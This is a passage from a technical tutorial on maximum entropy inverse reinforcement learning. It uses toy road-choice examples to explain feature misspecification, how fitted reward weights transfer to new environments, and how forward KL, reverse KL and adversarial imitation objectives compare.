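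| Tolerance 0.07 | 0.69, 1.33 | 3.32, 1.93 | 0.97 |
| Penalty $0.05\,\theta^2$ | 0.69, 1.33 | 2.13, 1.79 | 0.41 |
| Weight at most 1 | 0.847, 1.40 | 1, 1.46 | 0.14 |

The bound looks best here only because 1 happens to be close to the best-fitting weight. A driver who takes the quiet street with probability 0.9 on each stretch, independently, has a true weight of 2.20, so the linear model would fit perfectly without the bound. A bound of 1 makes the model misspecified, because the fitted probability then cannot exceed 0.73 and the divergence cannot fall below 0.176 nats. Renard and colleagues account for this with what they call the realisability error, the smallest amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the optimum under any permitted reward. It appears in their guarantee as a floor, and they note that more features or a larger set of permitted weights can reduce it.

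Tolerances and penalties also worsen the fit, even with unlimited data, if the analyst keeps them fixed. The penalty of 0.05 makes driver A's fit 0.005 nats worse even when the average is exactly 1.4, which is about the loss from sampling error at 140 trajectories. The usual remedy is to weaken the penalty as data accumulate, and the Bayesian reading of the penalty does this automatically. With five trajectories, the fit under a penalty of $0.05\,\theta^2$ per trajectory is the peak of the posterior under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2. With 100 trajectories, the same prior amounts to a penalty of $0.0025\,\theta^2$ per trajectory, and the weight for an average of 1.4 rises from 0.69 to 0.84.

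The natural way to set a tolerance is by the sampling error of the average. Driver A's average has a standard error of 0.08 at 100 trips and 0.36 at five. The analyst also has to estimate this error, which is hardest with small samples, where a tolerance is most needed. If five trips are identical, for example, their sample variance is zero, which suggests a tolerance of zero. The analyst then has to base the tolerance on the feature's possible range or on other data.

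With a relaxed match, the fitted policy may also no longer earn the same reward as the demonstrator. If a quiet stretch is worth 5, driver A earns 7 per trip and the policy with an average of 1.33 earns about 6.7. A modified worst-case guarantee for log loss still holds. If the demonstrator's true averages lie within the tolerance, the relaxed fit has the smallest worst-case loss over all behaviours within it. Its entropy is then an upper limit on its average log loss on the demonstrator, whereas under an exact match the two are equal. With a tolerance of 0.07 around 1.4, the fitted policy has an entropy of 1.275 nats and an average log loss of 1.227 nats on driver A.

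## What the fitted weights mean, and how they fare in a new environment

Driver A's fitted weight of 0.847 can be read as a summary of how driver A uses these two stretches of road, or as a claim that driver A wants quiet streets. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connect these readings to two uses of the method. Whether the reward matches the demonstrator's intentions hardly matters for imitation, but it is essential for learning the demonstrator's preferences. If the model is misspecified, the weight still summarizes how driver A uses the roads, but the claim about preferences may be false.

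As a summary, the weight has an exact meaning that involves no wants at all. It is the multiplier on the feature constraint, so it gives the rate at which the highest possible entropy falls as the required average rises:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu_i}\,\max_{\pi:\,\mu(\pi)=\mu} H_c(\pi) = -\theta_i.$$

For driver A, raising the required average from 1.40 to 1.41 quiet stretches lowers the highest achievable entropy by about 0.009 nats, which is roughly 0.01 times the fitted weight of 0.847. This holds regardless of why the driver chooses one road over the other.

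If the fitted weight of 0.847 measures how much driver A values a quiet stretch, it should stay the same when the road network changes, and the analyst should be able to use it to predict A's behaviour on the new network.

### A true reward for driver A

Driver A could be a single person with a reward of −0.693 for each quiet stretch and an extra 2.485 for each quiet stretch entered from another quiet one. This person dislikes turning off the main road for a single stretch but likes a trip entirely on quiet streets. A soft-optimal driver with this reward produces driver A's data exactly.

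| Route | True reward | Exponential of the reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQ | 1.099 | 3 | 0.6 |
| QM | −0.693 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| MQ | −0.693 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| MM | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The fitted weight is positive, yet driver A prefers a trip with no quiet stretches to a trip with one. Replacing a main road with a quiet street lowers the true reward by 0.693 when the other stretch is a main road and raises it by 1.792 when the other stretch is quiet. The model has only one weight to represent both changes, so the fit gives a value between them, 0.847.

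Even a correct reward needs careful interpretation, because the sign of one coefficient depends on which other features are in the reward. An earlier fit reproduced driver A with 0.549 per quiet stretch and 1.242 for staying on the same kind of road. This is the same reward plus a constant 1.242 per trip, although its coefficient for quiet stretches is positive. The choice of features doesn't affect comparisons between whole routes, so MM is better than QM by 0.693 under both versions.

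### Closing a street

Now the council closes the quiet street on the second stretch. Only QM and MM remain, with exponentials 0.5 and 1, so driver A chooses the quiet street on the first stretch with probability 1/3. The old weight predicts 0.7. Its forward KL from the new behaviour is 0.285 nats, compared with 0.057 for a weight of zero, so the analyst would have predicted better by assuming that driver A has no preference. Refitting on trips from the changed network gives a weight of $\log(1/2) = -0.693$.

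Closing the main road on the second stretch has the opposite effect.

| Open on the second stretch | Driver A's probability of quiet on the first | Prediction from the old weight | Refitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both roads | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.847 |
| Main road only | 0.33 | 0.70 | −0.693 |
| Quiet street only | 0.86 | 0.70 | 1.792 |

Driver A reacts to the closure in these examples, but the fitted weight can change even if the policy stays the same in every state. Suppose all the roads are open and the recorded trips start at the second stretch. If every trip starts from a main road, driver A takes the quiet street on a third of them, and the weight is −0.693. If every trip starts from a quiet street, driver A takes the quiet street on 6/7 of them, and the weight is 1.792. With a mixture, the weight is positive when more than about 32% of trips start from a quiet street. An analyst could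 therefore reverse the apparent preference by recording at a different place.

The best-fitting weights solve $\mu(\pi_\theta) = \mu_E$, and both sides depend on the transition probabilities and the starting states. If the span of the features contains the true reward and the demonstrator is soft-optimal for it, the true weights solve the equation in every environment. Otherwise, the solution generally changes from one environment to another, so we cannot attribute the weights to the demonstrator alone.

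### What a disagreement between environments can reveal

An analyst with demonstrations from two environments can use this dependence as a test, by fitting the weights separately and comparing them. With 100 trips from each network, driver A's weights of 0.847 and −0.693 have standard errors of about 0.19 and 0.21. Their difference is more than five standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. Adding a feature for two quiet stretches in a row removes the disagreement, because weights of −0.693 and 2.485 fit both networks. (The closed network alone could not have revealed the second weight, since nobody there can drive two quiet stretches.)

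A clear disagreement can have causes other than a missing feature. The demonstrator's temperature may differ between the environments, although this would only rescale the weights without changing their signs. The analyst may have the wrong transition probabilities or discount factor for one environment. The closure may have changed something unrecorded, such as congestion on the main road, or the driver may still be learning the new layout. A fixed penalty on the weights can also shrink them by different amounts in the two fits.

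Redundant features are another cause, even when the model is right. Suppose the analyst gives one weight to quiet stretches and another to main-road stretches. Every trip has two stretches, so adding the same number to both weights doesn't change the predicted probability of any trip. The pairs (0.847, 0) and (0, −0.847) therefore fit driver A equally well. Then the council opens a car park after the first stretch, where drivers may end the trip for a reward of zero. The first pair predicts that 23% of drivers will stop there, and the second predicts 41%. The original trips contain no information about which prediction is better.

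This problem can be severe. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests it on random environments with 20 states and five actions. The demonstrators are soft-optimal and every state and action has its own feature, so there is no misspecification. After 100 demonstrations in a single environment, the learned reward led to a worst-case loss of 0.182 across 1,000 new environments, more than the 0.150 from copying the demonstrator's action probabilities. When the learner instead cycled through ten different environments, the loss fell to 0.032. Poor transfer from one environment is therefore weak evidence of misspecification unless the analyst has checked that demonstrations in the first environment could determine the weights that matter in the second.

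Agreement with the prediction doesn't prove the model correct either. If driver A doesn't know about the closed street, the first choice is still quiet with probability 0.7, as the old weight predicts. The same happens if "driver A" is the pooled record of fifteen drivers with different preferences. Each of them ignores the other stretch, so the pooled probability on the first stretch stays at 0.7 after the closure, even though none of the fifteen has a weight of 0.847.

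### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Most theoretical results on the reliability of inferred rewards concern a different error from the one in driver A's fit. They assume that the analyst's class of rewards contains the true one, but that the analyst is wrong about how the demonstrator acts on it. This error is worth studying because the usual models leave out hyperbolic discounting, which gives short delays disproportionate weight, and sensitivity to risk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to evidence that people discount this way and are often sensitive to risk.

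An inferred reward doesn't have to equal the true one to be usable. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate count it as equivalent if it ranks all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards do this exactly when one can turn into the other by a combination of three changes:

- multiplying the reward by a positive number;
- potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state, so that the additions cancel along a trajectory apart from a term for the starting state;
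- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

The later paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no criterion with a distance. Skalse and Abate remove the shaping and the redistribution from both rewards, scale each to length 1 and take half the Euclidean distance between them. This distance is 0 for rewards that rank policies the same way and 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite order.

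They use this distance to characterise every behavioural error that a soft-optimal model tolerates. The inferred reward is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true one if and only if the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model would under some permitted reward within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. A wrong temperature only rescales the reward, so the distance stays at zero.

A model with the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities fails the condition. If the class contains all rewards, then for any error in either, however small, the inferred reward is at least 0.5 away from the true reward for some true rewards. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards.

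The railway barrier shows how such a small error can have this effect. Suppose a driver who takes the shortcut gains 100 if the barrier is open and loses 100 if it is closed, and knows that it is open 51% of the time. The shortcut is worth 2 on average, so a soft-optimal driver takes it with probability 0.88. An analyst who believes the barrier is open half the time can explain this by a fixed bonus of 2 for using the shortcut. If the true chance falls to 49%, the driver's probability drops to 0.12, but the analyst still predicts 0.88. A small error in the discount factor can have a similar effect. Giving up 90 now to receive 100 at the next step has a net value of 0 if the discount factor is 0.9, and 1 if it is 0.91.

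These examples need rewards with large gains and losses that nearly cancel, and a small span may not contain any. If the only feature counts quiet stretches, an error in the discount factor is harmless. A soft-optimal driver makes the same choices under every discount factor, because the first choice doesn't affect the value of the second. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the class of rewards might avoid some of their negative results. They add that the restricted class must still contain the true reward, and the span doesn't contain Driver A's.

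They also examine when a small change in behaviour can cause a large change in the inferred reward. This can happen unless rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. That condition fails for every continuous behavioural model if the class of candidate rewards includes all rewards of some fixed length. The span of a few features generally does not include them all, but a weaker form of the problem remains. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 per quiet stretch rank all policies in opposite orders, yet they give a quiet stretch probabilities of 0.5025 and 0.4975. The problem is less serious if the analyst knows that the weight is at least 0.5 in absolute value, because the probability is then at least 0.62 or at most 0.38.

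Driver A does not fit this framework well. If the permitted rewards are only those in the span of the features, the true reward is excluded and the model cannot produce the observed policy. Skalse and Abate's definition rules out both. If all rewards are permitted, driver A is soft-optimal for one of them and the model's assumptions hold. The framework can handle a driver with a simple reward and odd habits, but not a case where the analyst's features cannot express what the driver wants.

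### Worst cases and ordinary biases

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They measure error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and error in the model of behaviour as a KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's.

Their first theorem shows that, with continuous actions, for any data set and any assumed model there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, in every state and under every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters exceeds half its largest possible value. This does not depend on an unlucky sample, since the recorded actions are the person's most likely ones.

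In an illustration by Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter determines whether low or high numbers earn more reward. The person behaves as the model assumes, except when the parameter is almost zero. Then the probability density is a billion times higher in a minute interval around the single recorded number. If the interval is narrow enough, this spike contains hardly any probability and the KL divergence is tiny, but the recorded number becomes evidence that the parameter is near zero. The assumed model has no spike, so an analyst using it may infer a quite different value. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the spikes have to be exactly at the recorded actions.

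Their second theorem excludes these spikes by assuming strong log-concavity: the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards in the parameters at a rate of at least $c$, both for the person and for the model. They also assume that the true parameters are the only ones that fit best. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta_{\text{true}}\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D\big(\pi_{\text{person}}(\cdot\mid s;\theta_{\text{true}})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{model}}(\cdot\mid s;\theta_{\text{true}})\big)\Big],$$

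where $\tilde\theta$ are the inferred parameters and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. A better model of behaviour therefore guarantees a smaller bound on the error.

The constant matters in practice. For the linear road model, the curvature is $p(1-p)$. This is at least 0.105 if the weight lies between −2 and 2, but it has no positive lower bound if the weight is unlimited. Even with the weight between −2 and 2, a divergence of 0.01 nats allows an error of about 0.44 in the weight. Random outcomes can also violate the condition by making the likelihood non-concave.

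This theorem doesn't cover driver A even if we call −0.693 the true weight and treat the bonus for two quiet stretches as a bias, because strong log-concavity then fails for the driver's first choice at some weights, including 1. The bound also uses the divergence at the true weight, which is 0.35 nats per choice, whereas an analyst would estimate the divergence at the fitted weight, which is 0.07. A model can therefore come close to the demonstrator's behaviour at fitted weights that are far from the true ones.

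Hong and colleagues test ordinary biases rather than adversarial ones. In three small grid worlds, an agent chooses between a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move has a 30% chance of going astray. The simulated demonstrators either underestimate this risk or care too little about later rewards. In both cases, when the assumed behaviour diverged only slightly from the actual behaviour, the error in the inferred value was also small. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, when the demonstrators misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning.

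The experimenters also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the experimenters moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitated play, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell. This is good evidence that typical errors in a model of behaviour need not be disastrous. But each experiment had only one unknown number, and the reward class always contained the intended task, so none of them tested what happens when a feature is missing.

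The two groups also disagree about what counts as a small error. Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters can be misleading. In the driver example, weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but give opposite rankings, while weights of 1 and 10 are far apart but give the same ranking. Hong and colleagues had chosen parameter distance because no bound on performance is possible without knowing the new environment. Some environments amplify even a slight error in the reward.

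The results of Hong and colleagues on wrong transition probabilities are compatible with those of Skalse and Abate. Hong and colleagues bound the resulting change in behaviour by a quantity proportional to the error in the probabilities and to the largest possible reward, so their guarantee is weak in cases like that of the driver who gains or loses 100 at the barrier. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size and look for the worst one.

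### Demonstrations from a different environment

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that fits a reward in its own environment to averages recorded in another. For example, an autonomous car might learn from demonstrations by a car with different brakes. This kind of fitting differs from using an already fitted weight in a new environment, and the difference matters even when the model is correct.

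Driver B takes the shortcut with probability 0.8 when the barrier is open half the time, and scores 0.4 on average. Suppose a learner drives where the barrier is open 60% of the time. If it matches the average of 0.4, it takes the shortcut with probability 0.67, less often than driver B did, even though the shortcut is now more attractive. If it uses driver B's weight of 2.77 instead, it takes the shortcut with probability 0.84 and scores 0.50, as driver B would there. So when the model is correct, a learner in a new environment should reuse the weights rather than the averages, because the averages depend on the environment where they were recorded.

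Viano and colleagues bound the loss from matching the wrong averages. They compare this learner with one that receives demonstrations from its own environment, and show that their expected discounted rewards differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\big\|P_L(\cdot\mid s,a) - P_E(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1.$$

Here $P_L$ and $P_E$ are the transition probabilities of the learner and the expert, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the true reward. The bound is provably tight, but it grows quickly with the length of the task. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1 between the transition probabilities, it allows a loss of 9 when the return of any policy is at most 10.

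The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that every state has its own feature, so every such reward is a linear combination of the features. Viano and colleagues leave out rewards for actions because an action's value depends on where it leads, which may differ in the learner's environment. They also need conditions under which a match exists. For instance, a learner who cannot use the second quiet street can never match driver A's average of 1.4 quiet stretches.

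### A reward that fits exactly can still be wrong

Adding features until the fit is exact removes the entropy gap due to missing features, but it doesn't ensure that the reward describes what the demonstrator wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes the reward implied by the model from the agent's structural reward, which drives the choices. The two can differ if the agent doesn't choose the way the model assumes. For the fifteen pooled drivers, an exact fit can give weights of −0.693 per quiet stretch and 2.485 for two in a row, although none of the drivers cares about having two in a row.

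Even when the model of behaviour is right, many rewards imply the same policy. The paper selects one by a normalisation, such as fixing the reward of a known action in every state. For driver A, three different rewards reproduce the original trips perfectly: $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the reward we get by setting every main-road stretch to zero, and the reward we get by setting every quiet stretch to zero.

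Now suppose a diversion takes every driver onto a main road just before the second stretch. The first choice then no longer affects the second, and the three rewards give different predictions.

| Reward | Predicted probability of quiet on the first stretch |
|---|---|
| $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ | 0.70 |
| Main road set to zero | 0.33 |
| Quiet street set to zero | 0.86 |

If driver A has the true reward given above, 0.33 is correct, because the main road is worth zero in every state. Trips on the original roads cannot confirm this, so the analyst has to know it from another source.

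The paper also proves that, under the original transition probabilities and discount factor, all these rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies, so the choice of normalisation does not affect the comparison. The choice matters when the dynamics or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself.

### Learning from several environments

Demonstrations in different environments can replace some of these outside assumptions, because behavior in one environment may reveal parts of the reward that behavior in another leaves ambiguous. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner choose where the expert demonstrates next. After a warm-up that cycles through the available environments, the learner picks the one expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

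In a test with 100 random mazes, the method often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable places were worth the same.

For soft-optimal experts with a linear reward, the paper proves that the loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. A new environment may add a loss that more data cannot remove, if behaviour there depends on weights that could not be determined from any of the earlier environments. The paper extends these guarantees to misspecified experts, such as those whose temperature differs from the assumed one, but with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. Its experiments use only experts that fit the model, so they do not measure how large this error is in practice.

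Adding a second environment does not make a linear fit recover driver A's true reward. With equal numbers of trips from the open network and the network without the second quiet street, the best single weight is 0.31. This weight predicts 1.16 quiet stretches per trip on the open network, where driver A averages 1.4, and 0.58 on the other, where driver A averages 0.33. With nine trips from the open network for every one from the other, the best weight is 0.76. Unless the learner adds the missing feature, the weight it finds is a compromise that depends on the environments it chooses.

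## Other definitions of the closest policy

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning searches the soft-optimal policies of linear rewards and returns the one with the smallest forward KL divergence from the demonstrator. An analyst could instead search a different family of policies or use a different divergence. If the family contains the demonstrator, the choice of divergence matters little with enough data, because every divergence is zero at a perfect match. Under misspecification, these choices lead to different policies, most of which do not match the demonstrator's feature expectations.

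### Fitting the policy directly

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the recorded choices by supervised learning, without a reward or a model of the environment. Its maximum likelihood version maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) shows that this minimises the forward KL divergence between the demonstrator's trajectory distribution and the policy's, because the transition probabilities cancel. Behavioural cloning therefore minimises the same divergence as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but over a different family of policies.

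The largest such family has a free probability for every action in every state at every time step. Its best fit copies the demonstrator's average action probabilities $\bar\pi(a\mid s)$ and loses only the dependence on history. It also matches the demonstrator's average for every feature of states and actions, including features the analyst never listed. This is because the fitted policy starts from the same state distribution as the demonstrator and takes each action in each state as often as the demonstrator does, so it also reaches each state as often at every later step. For driver C at the railway crossings, the only remaining gap is the 0.139 nats due to ignoring history.

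Estimating the free probabilities requires data. If the state records the first road, driver A has three of them, and by classical theory the divergence after 100 trips is about 3/200 = 0.015 nats, compared with 0.141 for the single weight. But in a network the size of Pittsburgh's, most states would rarely or never appear in the record. Gammelli and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning as more generalisable because it identifies key features of the expert's behaviour instead of only copying actions. A reward defines a policy even in states nobody visited, but that policy may be wrong when the model is misspecified.

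In large environments, cloning therefore needs a restricted family too. To compare the two kinds of restriction, suppose roadworks stop drivers on the main road from turning off after the first stretch. The possible routes are then QQ, QM and MM, and only drivers who start on the quiet street have a second choice. In the policy-based family, drivers choose the quiet street with the same probability wherever they have a choice. The reward-based family has one weight per quiet stretch, and its drivers take into account that starting on the quiet street lets them choose again.

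We fit both families to three drivers. The planner is soft-optimal with a weight of log 2, and takes the quiet street with probability 6/7 at the first choice and 2/3 at the second. The habitual driver takes it with probability 0.7 at each choice. The third driver always takes QM.

| Driver | Average quiet stretches | Reward-based fit: average, KL | Policy-based fit: average, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
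| Planner | 1.43 | 1.43, 0 | 1.36, 0.048 |
| Habitual driver | 1.19 | 1.19, 0.033 | 1.19, 0 |
| Always QM | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.099 | 0.75, 1.386 |

The reward-based family is closer to a demonstrator who looks ahead, while the policy-based family is closer to one who follows a simple rule regardless of what comes next. Only the reward-based fit always matches the demonstrator's average. For example, the driver who always takes QM makes two choices per trip and chooses quiet once, so the policy-based fit gives the quiet choice a probability of 0.5. A driver following that policy reaches the second choice on only half of trips, and so averages 0.75 quiet stretches instead of 1.

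Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that cloning over a policy family is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning over the rewards $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ of its members. The equivalence holds for finite samples even when outcomes are random, because every state has value zero under these rewards, so transition luck cannot make the two methods differ. The feature match no longer holds, because the rewards do not form a linear span. For the policy-based family above, the reward at each choice is $\theta\phi - \log(1+e^\theta)$, which is not linear in the weight $\theta$.

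A policy can fit the expert's action distribution poorly without losing reward. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) gives an example in which the true reward is proportional to a feature of the action and the expert favours the two extreme actions on a scale. It shows that cloning with linear softmax policies, whose probabilities can only rise or only fall along the scale, stays far from this expert however much data there is. But for a single choice, these are also the soft-optimal policies of linear rewards. The maximum likelihood fit therefore matches the expert's average feature and earns exactly the expert's reward.

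### Boltzmann models with other values

A Boltzmann policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their values. Soft-optimal policies use values that allow for random choices later on. Another model uses ordinary optimal values, which assume the best action at every later step:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q^*_\theta(s,a)},\qquad Q^*_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*_\theta(s',a').$$

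It describes people who make mistakes now but plan as if they will make none later. In the rival model from the first Pittsburgh study, for example, drivers judge each turn by the best route still available.

For any Boltzmann policy with values $Q_\theta$, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s_t,a)\Big].$$

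*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) derives this form and shows that it reduces to the difference in feature expectations when the values are soft-optimal. In that case $\nabla_\theta Q_\theta$ is the expected feature total that the fitted policy collects from there on, so terms from consecutive steps cancel. With ordinary optimal values, $\nabla_\theta Q^*_\theta$ is the total that a driver who makes no errors would collect. The fitted driver makes errors, so the terms no longer cancel.

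On the roads with the closed turn-off, fitting this model to the driver who always takes QM gives a weight of 0.42. The fitted driver takes the quiet street with probability 0.70 at the first choice and 0.60 at the second, and averages 1.12 quiet stretches, compared with the demonstrator's 1.

Sanghvi and colleagues also place the conditional choice probability method, an estimator from econometrics, in this framework. It saves computation by using soft values under an estimate of the demonstrator's policy, so under misspecification it too generally fails to match the demonstrator's expected features. Repeating the procedure with each newly fitted policy converges to the maximum likelihood solution if the first estimate is close enough.

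Another variant lets the temperature depend on the state. In *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022) argue that taxi drivers may choose more carefully in some parts of a city than in others, and they learn the temperatures along with the reward. This larger family of policies can come closer to such drivers, but its maximum likelihood fit need not match the features, because state values divided by different temperatures do not cancel between steps. For example, if the temperature is set to 1 on the first stretch and 2 on the second, the maximum likelihood fit to driver A averages 1.36 quiet stretches instead of 1.4. Weighting the divergence at each step by that step's temperature would restore the match.

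### Maximum margin methods

Maximum margin methods look for weights under which each demonstrated trajectory beats the alternatives, by more when an alternative differs more. In the usual form, the loss on a recorded trip $\tau_i$ is

$$\max_\tau\big[\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)+\ell(\tau,\tau_i)\big]-\theta\cdot\phi(\tau_i),$$

where $\ell$ could count the stretches on which the two routes differ. For driver A, the average loss is

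$$1.4\max(0,\,1-\theta)+0.6\max(0,\,1+\theta).$$

Its minimum is at a weight of 1, and the policy that maximises this reward always takes QQ. Every driver who averages more than one quiet stretch gets the same weight, apart from the effect of the penalty that these methods usually put on large weights. The method learns which road the driver takes more often but not how often, so it describes a noisy demonstrator poorly, as the helicopter comparison also showed.

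Bashiri and colleagues use a game between a learner and an adversarial demonstrator, with losses that also count wrong actions. They turn the game into a convex problem whose size grows in proportion to the numbers of states, actions and steps, whereas an earlier algorithm could take exponential time. As in the game of guessing driver A's route, the learner's policy doesn't have to match the features.

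### Reverse KL

Reverse KL, $D(p_{\pi_\theta}\,\|\,p_E)$, averages over the fitted policy's trajectories instead of the demonstrator's. The symmetric population, half of whom prefer quiet streets and half main roads, shows how much the direction matters. Their pooled trips are QQ, QM, MQ and MM with probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. For a fitted driver who takes the quiet street with probability $p$ on each stretch, the reverse KL is

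$$-2H(p)+2p(1-p)\log 9-\log 0.45,$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of one choice. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=(2p-1)\log 9.$$

This holds at 0.5, and also at 0.75, where both sides equal log 3, and by symmetry at 0.25.

| Probability of quiet | Average quiet stretches | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.656 | 0.498 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
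| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.656 | 0.498 |

Forward KL has one minimum, at 0.5, which gives the population's average of one quiet stretch. For reverse KL, 0.5 is a local maximum. A search for the minimum of reverse KL ends at 0.25 or 0.75, depending on where it starts, and neither gives the population's average.

Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of common behaviours. Reverse KL is rather weakly mode-seeking here. Its fitted driver with $p=0.75$ changes roads on 37.5% of trips, compared with 50% for the forward fit and 10% in the data. The effect is stronger when the population divides more sharply. If QQ and MM are less than about 7.4 times as likely as QM and MQ, the reverse KL has a single minimum, at 0.5. If the pooled probabilities are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49, its minima are at 0.976 and 0.024, and the fitted driver changes roads on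 4.7% of trips.

Minimizing reverse KL can fail to match the demonstrator's feature averages even when there is only one minimum. When outcomes are deterministic, the gradient of reverse KL is the covariance, under the fitted policy, between the feature totals and $\log(p_{\pi_\theta}/p_E)$. This covariance is zero at the minimum, but that doesn't directly require the averages to match. For driver A, the only minimum is at a quiet probability of 0.774, so the fitted driver averages 1.55 quiet stretches per trip instead of 1.4. If each quiet stretch is worth 5, the fitted driver earns an average of 7.7 per trip, compared with driver A's 7.

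Reverse KL handles prohibitions well. The lorry driver takes QQ with probability 0.7 and MM with 0.3, and never changes roads. The policy for any finite weight gives some probability to a change, so its reverse KL is infinite. Only the limits "always QQ" and "always MM" have finite values, 0.357 and 1.204 nats. The best fit is therefore "always QQ", which follows the rule but never uses the main road.

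Computing the reverse KL also takes more information than the forward fit, which needs only the demonstrator's feature averages. The reverse fit requires the demonstrator's probability for every trajectory the fitted policy might produce, and recorded trips give only a rough estimate of those probabilities.

### Adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation methods train two models against each other. One, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's choices from the learner's, and the learner's policy trains to fool it, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes. They usually compare how often each state and action occurs, not whole trajectories. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, write several of these methods as divergences between state-action frequencies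 $\rho$. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, minimises

$$D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)-\lambda H_c(\pi).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their even mixture. A related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), minimises the reverse KL divergence between frequencies.

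Comparing state-action frequencies ignores some of the information in trajectories. Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between two policies' state-action frequencies is never larger than the same divergence between their trajectory distributions. For example, if the state records only which stretch comes next, driver A and the maximum entropy fit have identical frequencies, but the divergence between their trajectory distributions is 0.133 nats.

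If the policy family can reproduce all the demonstrator's frequencies, as a free policy for every state and time step can, minimising any divergence between the frequencies gives an exact match, and every feature keeps its average. With a restricted family, the averages generally change. The driver who takes QQ with probability 0.4 and QM with 0.6 averages 1.4 quiet stretches. If the state records the previous road, minimising the forward KL between frequencies, over drivers with the same quiet probability on both stretches, gives a probability of 0.8 and an average of 1.6. This happens because the first choice counts twice, once as an action and once as part of the next state. Minimising Jensen-Shannon divergence also changes the average. For driver A's routes, it gives a quiet probability of about 0.733 and an average of 1.47.

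GAIL's entropy term causes a mismatch even with a free policy. If a demonstrator takes the quiet street on a single stretch with probability 0.9, setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 lowers the fitted probability to 0.82. The divergence has zero slope at a perfect match but the entropy does not, so adding a little randomness lowers the total.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning belongs to the same general class. Ghasemipour and colleagues restate Ho and Ermon's result that the learner minimises $-H_c(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)$, where $\psi$ penalises candidate cost functions and $\psi^*$ is its convex conjugate. If $\psi$ is zero for costs in the span and infinite for all others, $\psi^*$ is zero when the feature expectations match and infinite otherwise. The learner then maximises causal entropy subject to matching the feature expectations. GAIL replaces this strict condition on a few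 averages with a mild penalty on differences in all frequencies.

### Experiments with different divergences

In 2019, two groups compared divergences in experiments. Ghasemipour and colleagues wanted to know why adversarial methods often outperform cloning. They built FAIRL, a forward-KL counterpart of AIRL, by changing only the policy's reward. If $h$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's frequency to the learner's, the reward is $h$ in AIRL and $-h\,e^{h}$ in FAIRL. They trained policies with AIRL, FAIRL and cloning on 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations for each of four simulated walking robots, using three random seeds per setting.

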